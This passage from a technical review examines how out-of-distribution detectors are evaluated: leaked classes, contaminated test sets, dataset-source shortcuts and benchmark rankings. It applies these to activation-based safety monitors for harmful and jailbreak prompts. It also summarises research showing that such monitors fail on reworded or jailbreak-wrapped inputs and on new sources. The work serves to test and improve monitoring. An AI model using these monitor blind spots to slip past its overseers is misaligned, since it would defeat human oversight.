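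The leaked results average almost exactly 0.5. To see why, suppose a builder fits a detector on every class and then labels each class OOD in turn without refitting. For any two classes A and B, the probabilities that A outscores B and that B outscores A add up to 1, so the AUROCs must average 0.5 if the classes are equally large. A class near the centre of the data, as memos apparently were in the signature space, falls below 0.5, while a widely scattered class lies above it, so a leak can go unnoticed if the affected class is scattered.

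### A test for this leak

Balachandran based a leakage test on the contradiction in the memo results. The suspect class counts as leaked if a supervised linear classifier separates it with an AUROC of at least 0.95 while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores stays below 0.65. The reasoning is that training makes a known class almost perfectly separable, whereas a new class that resembles the known ones may be only partly separable.

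He validated the test on 52 settings: the 20 leaks above, the same 20 classes after he removed them from the fit set, and 12 pairs in which the OOD images came from another dataset. The test found 18 of the 20 leaks and passed 31 of the 32 clean settings. Both misses involved the CIFAR-10 cat class, which had AUROCs of about 0.76 to 0.78 even while it was in the fit set. The false alarm came from the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD, a pair that is hard even without a leak. Balachandran had fixed both thresholds beforehand, using the memo case. He notes that the 52 settings are not independent because they share four networks.

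These results provide little evidence about the test's supervised condition. Only one of the 52 settings had a supervised AUROC below 0.95, and the density scores did well there, so the 0.65 cutoff alone would have given the same decisions. The supervised condition did change the decision in one text experiment. Posts about Mac hardware, a topic held out of training, had a density AUROC of 0.574 and a supervised AUROC of 0.910, so the test correctly passed them.

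The test could easily give a false alarm when applied to a safety monitor. A supervised classifier would probably separate AdvBench's harmful requests from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, since the two differ in source as well as content, but Ganguly and colleagues' Gaussian mixture scored well below chance on the same requests. With results like these, the test would indicate a leak even if the requests merely looked typical.

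The test's results also depend on the representation. On plain activations, it flagged the original memo leak on only two of five seeds. On the 77-number signatures of a ViT, it flagged all 15 leaked runs but also three of the five classes that Balachandran had removed from the fit set. The comparison before and after removal is more reliable on plain activations, where it correctly identified all 20 clean versions.

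Balachandran then audited 24 standard pairs of image datasets. Twelve had already appeared in the validation, including the only pair on which the test fired, which was the earlier false alarm. The 12 new pairs all passed. Since the OOD images in each pair come from a separate dataset, they are unlikely to include a class from the fit set. The leak arises when someone splits a single dataset by class, so the audit doesn't show how often it occurs in published work. The researchers who introduced the head-masking method had held out their OOD class properly. The faulty result first appeared in Balachandran's own earlier audit.

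With the splits corrected, his signature detector added nothing useful. It did worse than a Mahalanobis distance on plain activations in 10 of the 12 clean settings he tabulates. A supervised classifier trained on the same signatures usually beat the best density score by less than 0.1 AUROC, though the gap was 0.29 for the Mac hardware posts. He calls such anomalies "decodable but not detectable" because the signatures contain the information, but fitting a detector only on benign data doesn't reveal which direction matters.

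In an earlier version of the preprint, Balachandran claimed that this gap grows as the OOD data come closer to the benign data, with a correlation of −0.79. He retracted the claim because he had measured closeness by the plain Mahalanobis AUROC, which was often also the best density AUROC. Since the gap is the supervised AUROC minus the best density AUROC, this choice of measure produced part of the negative correlation. When he measured the distance between the datasets with a separate encoder, the correlation was −0.035.

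### Classes that overlap

A detector can also score below chance on a held-out class without any leakage. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, fitted detectors on all but one class of a dataset, treated the remaining class as the anomaly, and repeated this for every class. If the held-out images lie among the normal ones, a distance score can rank them as more typical than many normal images.

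They measure this overlap with an index that needs no detector. For each labelled image i, they find its k nearest neighbours and compute

ℓ(i) = (number of those neighbours with a different label)/k.

The average of ℓ(i) over the dataset is near 0 if each class forms its own cluster and near 1 if the classes are thoroughly mixed. The next table compares this average with the share of held-out classes whose AUROC fell below 0.5, averaged over three detectors (nearest-neighbour distance, local outlier factor and Isolation Forest). The datasets are Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet). The detectors ran on either raw pixels or the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to reconstruct images.

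| Dataset | Representation | Overlap index | Classes with AUROC below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | VAE codes | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE codes | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette | VAE codes | 0.84 | 50% |

Reversing the score would improve detection of the classes below 0.5 but worsen it for those above, and a builder doesn't know in advance which kind of anomaly will appear.

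The index clearly distinguishes Fashion-MNIST from the other two datasets. It predicts the share of reversed classes less precisely, since its value is almost the same for both Fashion-MNIST rows while the share differs by 20 percentage points. Raw pixels and VAE codes are much weaker representations than a trained classifier's activations, where CIFAR-10 classes overlap far less. A builder should therefore compute the index at the layer the detector uses.

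Balachandran ran a version of this index on his 52 settings and found that it could not identify leaks. It averaged 0.087 on the leaked settings and 0.094 on the clean ones, and its AUROC for telling them apart was 0.52. Much of this failure was inevitable because the index doesn't use the fit set. Removing a class from the fit set therefore leaves the index unchanged, and 40 of the 52 settings form before-and-after pairs for such removals. A leaked class also usually forms its own cluster, so its neighbours share its label and the index is low.

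Conversely, Balachandran's test passes an overlapping class if even a supervised classifier can't separate it well. Correcting the fit set removes a low AUROC caused by a leak, but a low AUROC caused by overlap is a true result for that layer. In that case, the builder has to find a better representation or accept that the detector will miss overlapping inputs.

### Ordinary objects in OOD test sets

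The OOD half of a test can also contain in-distribution examples. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each common OOD test set for ImageNet for objects from ImageNet's thousand classes. They found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 25.6% from Textures and 20.2% from ImageNet-O. The figures were much lower for OpenImage-O (4.9%) and a set of iNaturalist plants (2.5%).

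Some of the overlap came from class names. For example, Places has a hayfield class, and ImageNet has a hay class. Other images happened to have an ImageNet object in the background, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky.

If a share p of the "OOD" images is really in-distribution and scores accordingly, a detector with a true AUROC of A has a measured AUROC of

(1 − p)A + p/2.

With p = 0.595, a perfect detector would score 0.70. Detectors with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.85 would score 0.68 and 0.64, so the gap between them would shrink from 0.10 to 0.04. The ranking can also reverse, because a stronger network is more likely to recognise a familiar object in the background and accept the image, which the test counts as an error.

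Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect of contamination by removing the contaminated images and evaluating a ViT again. Their error measure was the percentage of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images. For softmax confidence, this error fell by 25.6 percentage points on Species and 19.6 on Places. For the Mahalanobis distance, it fell by 33.2 and 26.3 points. The contamination had therefore made the Mahalanobis distance's advantage over softmax confidence look smaller than it was.

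Their replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. The three researchers checked every image themselves and removed the ambiguous ones. Later work uses it alongside older sets. For example, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, another manually curated set with 31,807 images, as test data for ImageNet models, but also recommends ImageNet-O.

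Balachandran's test doesn't reliably detect this fault. His audit included CIFAR-10 networks with STL-10 as the OOD data, although the two datasets share nine of their ten classes. The best density scores had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.77, above the cutoff, so he counted both pairs as clean. Most of those STL-10 images are in-distribution by Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition. The detectors presumably responded to differences in how the two datasets were collected.

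### The dataset as a shortcut

Leaked classes and mislabelled test images usually make a detector look worse than it is, but differences between data sources can make it look much better. If every harmless prompt in a benchmark comes from one set of datasets and every harmful prompt from another, a detector can score well by distinguishing the two sets of datasets.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured leakage for supervised probes. It combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, including jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in emails, and ordinary questions. Merging two datasets that share a system prompt left 17, of which six were wholly malicious, five were wholly benign and six had both kinds of prompt. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset contributes to both the training and test data. For leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, Fomin trained on 16 datasets,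 tested on the other one, and repeated this for all 17. The table gives the AUROC over all test prompts together.

| Language model | Ordinary cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A linear classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from its Llama activations 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Leakage affects datasets that contain both benign and malicious prompts as well as those that contain only one class. In five of the mixed datasets, average accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower when the dataset was left out of training.

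The drop has causes other than shortcuts. Leaving out a dataset also removes its kind of attack from training, which makes the probe's task harder. The combined AUROC also pools scores from 17 separate probes whose scales differ, which can lower it even if each probe ranks its own test prompts well. Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. When he removed 14 seemingly dataset-specific features from a related classifier, its average AUROC changed by only 0.1 percentage points. The ordinary figure is still a poor guide to performance on new sources. The probe on Llama caught 98.9% of one left-out set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none of them.

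The type of task within a dataset can also be a cue. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, re-analysed results on RAGTruth. This dataset contains model answers labelled for hallucination, meaning statements that the supplied material doesn't support. The answers come from question answering, summarising, and turning structured data into text. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the data-to-text answers contained a hallucination, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries.

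A rule that labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer correct had an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal signals, had 0.733. Within each task, ReDeEP's AUROC was only 0.636 for questions, 0.577 for summaries and 0.395 for data-to-text. Most of its overall score could therefore come from telling the tasks apart. Data-to-text prompts are easy to identify from activations because they contain JSON, a structured data format, and a linear probe identified them perfectly.

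The same problem appears when researchers change the wording of prompts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious inputs degrade sharply on shifted data, and attributes this to shallow patterns. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, rewrote harmful and benign requests with new wording, persuasive framing and jailbreak wrappers. On these prompts, a classifier based on weighted word counts, which takes almost no compute to run, ranked harm better than Latent Guard, an activation-based monitor, in every model they tested.

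### What carries over to density scores

The same confound can inflate the AUROC of a density detector fitted only on benign data, even though the detector can't learn from labels that one dataset is malicious and another benign. This can happen when only the benign test prompts share a source with the fit set, as in Ganguly and colleagues' tests. The AUROC then combines detection of harm with detection of a new source.

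Source differences may affect a density score even more than a probe, because a probe can learn to ignore a source's peculiarities when that source contains both harmful and harmless prompts. In use, a density score will probably raise false alarms on harmless inputs from new sources.

JailDAM, a jailbreak detector for models that read images and text, shows this failure. It trains an autoencoder on benign data and flags inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly. This makes it a one-class detector, although its score is not a density. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) trained it on general-purpose images and questions and then tested it on harmless medical images. JailDAM's scores had separated benign from malicious inputs well in the original test, but the scores of the medical images almost completely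 overlapped those of the malicious inputs. Chen and colleagues warn that an operator of their own one-class detector who gets too many such false alarms may loosen the threshold, and the detector will then miss more real attacks.

Fomin also tested a Mahalanobis method, but it measures the distances to both a benign and a malicious mean, so it is supervised too. Its accuracy on left-out datasets was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the probe. He didn't run it under ordinary cross-validation, so we can't tell how much its accuracy fell on left-out datasets. None of these experiments measured how much worse a density score fitted only to benign data performs when a whole source is left out.

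A detector that fits no classifier can still pick up source cues through tuning. Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP, which they class as unsupervised, on a second dataset, Dolly. Its AUROC was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. A builder who chooses a layer by AUROC on known attacks could similarly pick the layer that best separates sources, or one that responds to an irrelevant cue in the prompts, such as the character names used with Johnston and colleagues' "quirky" models.

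### Cheap checks

Builders can run three checks on stored activations, without retraining the network.

In a benign-against-benign check, the builder computes the AUROC between two groups of harmless examples, treating one as OOD. If both groups are fresh and come from the same sources, the AUROC should be close to 0.5. With 500 independent examples in each group, chance would rarely move it outside 0.46 to 0.54. A clear departure from 0.5 suggests that one group was in the fit set or that the groups differ in some unintended way.

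The builder then repeats the comparison with harmless examples from a source absent from the fit set. If the detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on attacks and 0.93 on these harmless examples, it has little ability to tell an attack from a new kind of harmless input. The AUROC between the attacks and the new harmless examples measures that ability directly. The comparison is strictest when the harmless examples match the attacks in format and length.

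**Fit-set exclusion.** For each OOD group, the builder removes any examples of the same class, template or attack type from the fit set, refits the detector and scores the group again. In Balachandran's image experiments, this raised the average Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.50 to 0.94. In a safety monitor, the leaked examples are probably attacks in chat logs that someone assumed were benign. Removing the same number of random examples as a control shows how much of the change comes from the smaller fit set. If the network was trained on the removed examples, the new AUROC still overstates how well the detector would do on a class the network has never seen.

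The builder fits and calibrates the detector on all but one of the benign sources, measures the false-positive rate on the source left out, and repeats this for each source. The individual rates matter more than their average, because the average can hide a high rate for one group of users. If attacks influenced the choice of settings, the builder also leaves out each attack source in turn.

The builder has to remove duplicates before leaving out a dataset. Fomin found that 10.5% of his prompts, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset, so leaving out one dataset didn't fully remove its contents. Refitting without one source is fast. For a Mahalanobis detector, the builder needs to store only the number of examples, the sum of z and the sum of zzᵀ for each source, and can then subtract one source's totals and recompute the mean and covariance. A nearest-neighbour detector only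 has to skip that source's stored vectors.

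## Comparisons on image models

The largest comparisons of density scores use image networks. Some cover dozens of networks and others cover dozens of scores, and the best-performing score often changes with the network, the benign data or the kind of anomaly.

### The OpenOOD protocol

Many of these comparisons draw on OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Its in-distribution datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Detectors are fitted on the network's own training images (1.2 million for ImageNet). The benchmark splits ImageNet's official validation set into 45,000 images for testing and 5,000 for choosing settings.

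| Benign data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 classes held out of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 classes held out of Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet, both versions | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Part of OpenImage-O |

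Researchers may use the tuning images to choose a score's settings and, if they train a network themselves, to decide which saved version to keep. The tuning images share no classes with the OOD test images, but they share a source with one test set in each row. Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O therefore test a tuned detector on new classes but not on a new source, which is less strict than the three-dataset protocol of Shafaei, Schmidt and Little. The first version of OpenOOD had a more serious fault because, for methods that train on OOD images, some of the training classes reappeared in the test, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

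The benchmark also has a "full-spectrum" setting, which adds images of known classes with altered style or quality to the benign half of the test. This is the closest image research comes to a benign shift in a monitor's inputs, and Zhang and colleagues found it hard for every method. The studies below use the standard setting, so they don't measure false alarms on such images.

In the standard setting, Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found that no method won on every dataset.

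### How vector length distorts the distance

Müller and Hein investigated why the Mahalanobis distance works on one network and fails on another that classifies just as well. SwinV2-B, a type of vision transformer, is 87.1% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 84.5% for ViT-B, a plainer transformer trained with a recipe called augreg. With thresholds that accept 95% of ordinary images, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly accepted 58.2% of NINCO's OOD images on SwinV2-B but only 31.3% on ViT-B. This error rate is called the FPR95.

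The difference comes from vector length, which should barely vary within a class if the detector's Gaussian model holds. For example, if 1,024 coordinates had mean zero and equal variance, lengths would typically vary by only about 2%. Müller and Hein sampled vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B and found that the real vectors varied far more in length than the sampled ones. In the ViT, the real lengths roughly matched the Gaussian prediction.

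Differences in vector length between classes can mislead the detector. Suppose vectors in class A have a length of about 10 and typically lie 1 unit from their class mean in some direction, while vectors in class B are three times as long and lie 3 units from theirs. The shared variance is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. This direction then adds about 1/5 = 0.2 to the squared distance for an ordinary image in class A and 9/5 = 1.8 for one in class B. For an OOD image with a short vector, 2 units from the mean of class A, it adds 4/5 = 0.8. The OOD image is twice as far from the mean as a typical member of class A but scores lower than an ordinary image of class B. Dividing every vector by its length gives both classes a typical deviation of about 0.1 and the OOD image one of 0.2, so the OOD image scores four times as high as an ordinary image of either class.

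The measurements fit this explanation. Detection improved when Müller and Hein lengthened the OOD vectors and got worse when they shortened them. Normalising also made the class variances more alike. A measure of how far each class's variance departs from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3-B, but stayed at 0.05 for the augreg ViT. False alarms on SwinV2-B also became more evenly spread, affecting 728 of the 1,000 classes instead of 634.

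They then tested 44 ImageNet networks on the benchmark's five OOD datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 in percent for some of these networks and for all 44.

| Network | Softmax confidence | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 43.4 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 36.5 | 31.2 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
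| ViT-B, pretrained with CLIP | 42.2 | 35.6 | 43.2 | 28.1 |
| ViT-L, augreg, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 40.2 | 50.6 | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 67.8 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive training | 54.0 | 47.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| Average of all 44 | 52.7 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

The normalised distance was the best of 16 scores on 30 of the 44 networks. Its average gain over the plain distance was 7.6 points, or about 6.6 without the contrastive ResNet-50. On NINCO, the cleanest of the five datasets, the gain was 10.9 points. The normalised distance did worse than the plain distance on three networks: the ResNet-50 and ViT-L in the table, and the augreg ViT-B.

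Normalising also fixed failures on images that should be trivial to detect. Müller and Hein tested 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as noise, and counted a kind as a failure if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images. The plain distance failed on 5 kinds with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with a CLIP-pretrained ViT, while the normalised distance failed on none. On CIFAR-100, with eight smaller networks, normalising reduced the average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1%, compared with 50.9% for the nearest-neighbour score.

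### What the shape of the benign data predicts

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found a much smaller benefit from normalising. Across 12 transformers and the same five OOD datasets, normalising reduced the average FPR95 only from 37.2% to 36.0%. The choice of networks explains part of the difference. The 24 ViT, DeiT3 and EVA02 networks in Müller and Hein's results, which resemble these 12 transformers, gained about 5 points on average. That is less than the overall gain of 7.6 points but still well above the 1.2 points found here, so the particular trained versions or implementation details presumably matter as well.

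The relative Mahalanobis distance also averaged 37.2% on these 12 networks, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. It helped most on networks pretrained on other data and never fine-tuned on ImageNet. Higher classification accuracy did not reliably go with better detection, even when networks differed in accuracy by more than ten points.

Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score using only the highest-variance directions, then only the lowest-variance ones, to see which were useful for detection. A few high-variance directions were enough on some networks, while others required most of the directions. On one ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the score detected OOD images best with the low-variance directions. A projection that helps on one network can therefore discard the directions useful for detection on another.

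They then looked for properties of the benign activations that predict how well the detector will work. One is the local dimension, meaning the number of directions in which a vector's close neighbours spread out. With r_j as the distance from z to its jth nearest neighbour and k = 50, the estimate is

m(z) = −1 / [(1/k) ∑ⱼ log(r_j/r_k)],

averaged over the benign data. The other is how quickly the variance within classes falls from one eigenvector to the next. They sort the eigenvalues, fit a straight line to their logarithms,

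log λᵢ = a + s·i,

and take the slope's magnitude, |s|. Networks with a low product m|s| tended to have a low FPR95, for the plain and the relative distance alike. A builder can compute this product without any OOD examples, although the within-class variances require class labels. For a single Gaussian without labels, the version most monitors would use, performance correlated mainly with the covariance of the whole benign set.

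They also used the product to tune the normalisation. Instead of dividing each vector by its length, they divided it by a power of the length:

φ_β(z) = z/‖z‖^β

With β = 0 the vector is unchanged, and with β = 1 it has length 1. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative. The rule for choosing β computes m|s| for values of β between −2 and 2 and picks the value at the curve's most pronounced turning point. The rule reduced the average FPR95 to 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for ordinary normalising, and beat both β = 0 and β = 1 on 7 of the 12 networks.

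The theory behind the rule is weak. Networks with a low product tend to have better detection, yet the rule picks the highest value of the product on many networks and the lowest on others. Janiak and colleagues correctly point out that a pattern across networks need not hold as β changes within one network, but then the main evidence for the rule is the 0.7-point improvement.

### Architecture, training and layer

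Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch in three ways, and on a fine-tuned ViT. The benign data came from CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They trained each kind of model with five random seeds and chose settings using only benign data. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the benign data in the representation of CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions. They then used statistical tests to find the group of scores that could not be told apart from the best.

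On VGG-13, the leading scores for near-OOD images were mostly computed from the classifier's outputs. For images further from the training distribution, the leading scores were based on class means, decision boundaries or nearest neighbours. On the ViT, the leading scores for middle and far OOD images mostly measured how much of an activation lies outside the main subspace of benign activations. Even with the same architecture, the ranking of scores depended on the training method. One of the three training methods, which lets the classifier decline to answer for a penalty, brought the plain Mahalanobis distance into the leading group for far-OOD images on VGG-13.

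The normalised distance ranked higher on ImageNet networks than on small images, so a study on small images alone would have underrated it. On small images, it beat the plain distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the ViT, but rarely reached the leading group. In a separate test on ImageNet networks, it was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more than any other score, while the plain distance was best in 6%.

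Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these changes to neural collapse, a pattern in which the activations of each class move close to their mean during training and the class means align with the classifier's weights. VGG-13 showed much stronger collapse than the ViT. When they compared trained models in pairs, models with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70.

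They also trained a simple model to predict a shortlist of good scores from collapse measurements alone. When the model was trained on VGG-13 and applied to ResNet-18, another convolutional network, the best score on its shortlist fell short of the best available score by 55% to 80% less on average than the strongest fixed choice did. This comparison favours the shortlist, because it uses the best of about eight scores, and someone building a detector would still have to pick one. Random shortlists of the same size did worse on ResNet-18, so the measurements carried information. On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones. The prediction therefore works between closely related networks, but there is no evidence that it would work for a language model.

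The best-performing score can depend on the choice of layer, even within one network. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, trained a ResNet-18 to recognise a lung condition in chest X-rays of patients with no implanted devices or tubes, then used X-rays showing pacemakers as OOD data. In a second test, they trained on men's X-rays and used women's as OOD data.

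| Score | AUROC, pacemakers | AUROC, women's X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| Mahalanobis, sum over all layers | 0.645 | 0.643 |
| Mahalanobis, sum without the last hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.703 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer in hindsight | 0.751 | 0.722 |

At the last hidden layer, where researchers usually apply it, the Mahalanobis distance performed worse than softmax confidence. Summed over the other layers, it outperformed softmax confidence by 0.13 in both tests. The best layer also depended on the anomaly. When Anthony and Kamnitsas pasted artificial shapes onto the X-rays, grey squares and white rings were easiest to detect at different depths, and layer weights tuned for one shape worsened detection of the other.

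### Larger encoders narrow the gap

The choice of score may matter less with larger models trained on broader data. Barkley and colleagues tested this on 59 pairings of a model with a detection task, 51 with images and 8 with text. They did not fine-tune the models, and they compared a single global Gaussian with a much more flexible score that uses a diffusion model.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. Theirs is a small network trained on benign activations with Gaussian noise added, and it provides an estimate of s(z), the direction in which the density of the benign activations rises fastest. From this they compute

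T(z) = ‖s(z)‖²/κ(z),

where κ(z) is minus the sum of the derivatives ∂sᵢ/∂zᵢ and measures how sharply the log density curves around z. For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and κ = d, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/d, which is close to 1 for typical vectors. The detector then learns which values of T are common among benign examples and flags inputs with uncommon values, whether high or low. The score is local because s and κ depend on the density near z.

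The next table gives the results on the harder image task and on both text tasks. The image encoders are three sizes of DINOv3, which learns from images without labels. In CLINC150, the out-of-scope queries are the OOD data. In the SST task, the benign texts are film reviews and the OOD texts come from other collections. The last column is the Mahalanobis AUROC minus the diffusion AUROC.

| Model | Task | Mahalanobis | Diffusion score | Difference |
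|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 0.707 | 0.614 | 0.093 |
| DINOv3 base | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 0.797 | 0.834 | −0.037 |
| DINOv3 large | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | 0.887 | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| BERT | CLINC150 | 0.791 | 0.815 | −0.024 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | CLINC150 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | CLINC150 | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-4B | CLINC150 | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.003 |
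| BERT | SST | 0.965 | 0.802 | 0.163 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | SST | 0.939 | 0.764 | 0.175 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SST | 0.934 | 0.876 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-4B | SST | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.002 |

On ImageNet-200 and SST, the gap between the flexible and simple scores almost disappears with the largest model. On CLINC150, there is no gap even with the smallest Qwen3 model. Nine easier image tasks add little to the comparison, because both scores average above 0.98 with every size of DINOv3 and can hardly differ. On SST, the gap narrows because the flexible score improves while the simple one hardly changes, and the best result comes from the Gaussian on BERT, the oldest model. The Gaussian is never more than 0.04 behind in the table, which is good evidence for trying it first.

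The diffusion score needs a noise level. Barkley and colleagues chose about 0.1 after testing several values on one task, with SVHN digits as benign data and CelebA faces as OOD, and then used it everywhere. That task is also one of the nine easy ones in their results, but reusing it matters little because both scores separate the two datasets almost perfectly. It matters more that a level chosen on images might not suit a small language model, since this could explain some of the early gap on SST. In a later sweep over all 59 pairings, a broad range of levels worked well on average for images and text, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for a particular model.

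Not every result improves with larger or newer models. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the Gaussian's AUROC fell from 0.997 with the smallest DINOv3 to 0.983 with the largest. Against CIFAR-100, the base-size DINOv2, from the previous generation, did better than its DINOv3 counterpart (0.952 versus 0.923). Two scores are also too few to show that the choice of score stops mattering in general.

### The objection that distance is the wrong question

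Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores can't solve the underlying problem. OOD detection is meant to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a distance in activation space measures whether the input's activations are untypical. The two answers can differ because training rewards a classifier only for learning features that help it separate its own classes.

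A ResNet-18 was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, with dogs as the OOD class. Dogs and cats overlapped heavily in the network's activations, and the Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.537. Training had not required the network to represent what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

To see whether larger networks have the same problem, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled benign and OOD activations from four ImageNet networks. On the harder OOD datasets, even this classifier could not separate the two clearly. They treat the remaining error as a lower limit for every score computed from the activations, but a nonlinear score, such as a distance, could do better. For example, if OOD activations surrounded the benign ones on all sides, no linear boundary could separate them, but the distance from the mean easily would. The result still shows that much of the information a detector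 would need is missing or hard to extract.

Their other experiment concerns information that is present but hidden among irrelevant directions. They ran a principal component analysis on the benign and OOD activations together and kept the number of components that gave the best Mahalanobis AUROC, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. This shows how much the irrelevant directions hurt detection, but the method is not a usable detector because it is tuned on the anomalies in the test. When they chose the components for one OOD dataset, ImageNet-OOD, detection of Textures and iNaturalist got worse, so a builder with only benign data can't know which directions to keep.

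The best reply to the first part of the objection is that many current models are not classifiers with a few labels. An encoder such as DINOv3 is trained on varied images without labels that determine which distinctions matter, so it should represent the difference between cats and dogs. Barkley and colleagues do not discuss the objection, but they found that the AUROC of a plain Gaussian on ImageNet-200 rose from 0.707 to 0.887 as the encoder got larger, without labels or fine-tuning. Li and colleagues are right that scale doesn't remove the mismatch between the two questions, but in these tests it made the resulting errors much less frequent. A language model trained to predict varied text should also represent far more than one classification task requires. A guard model fine-tuned on safe and unsafe labels is more like the cat-and-truck network, although in Feng and colleagues' tests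 the fine-tuned activations gave the better detector.

The second part is harder to answer, because the best test of whether an input came from one distribution or another compares its probability under both, and a detector fitted on benign data can estimate only one of these probabilities. Every one-class method has this limit, whatever network it uses. An operator can accept the limit by treating the score as a measure of how untypical an input is and testing how often the detector catches specific anomalies. But good results on those anomalies don't guarantee good results on others, which may differ from the benign data in other directions.

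### How far a single ranking carries

Müller and Hein's results show that a study of one network can easily mislead. The plain Mahalanobis distance had a lower FPR95 than the nearest-neighbour score on 35 of their 44 networks and a higher one on the other 9. Its FPR95 was 30 points lower on the augreg ViT-L but 8 points higher on the CLIP-pretrained ViT-B.

The ranking of detectors can also reverse from one OOD dataset to another, even on the same network. On SwinV2-B, the energy score, which is computed from the classifier's outputs, had an FPR95 of 47.8% on SSB-hard, against 62.0% for the normalised Mahalanobis distance. On iNaturalist, the FPR95 was 13.9% for the energy score and 1.6% for the distance. The distance did better on average over the five datasets, but a benchmark with more datasets like SSB-hard would have favoured the energy score.

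A ranking from one network and one benchmark is therefore good evidence about that network, at that layer, for anomalies like those in the test. It can justify trying a score on another network, but not choosing it there without a new comparison. The evidence for length normalisation is stronger because it comes from 44 networks, and a builder can check the mechanism on benign data by comparing the spread of the vectors' lengths with the spread expected under the fitted Gaussian. Even so, the normalised distance had an average FPR95 of 17.7% on the best network and 52.5% on the worst, a far larger difference than the 7.6 points gained from normalising. A detector's published error rate on one network is thus a poor predictor of its error rate on another, even when the score is a sensible choice for both.

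## Comparisons on language models

Barkley and colleagues fitted Gaussians to language-model activations and used texts on a new topic or from a new source as the anomalies. A safety monitor should instead detect a change in behaviour, such as a wrong or harmful answer. Examples of such behaviour nearly always differ from the fit set in other ways too, and a density score responds to every difference.

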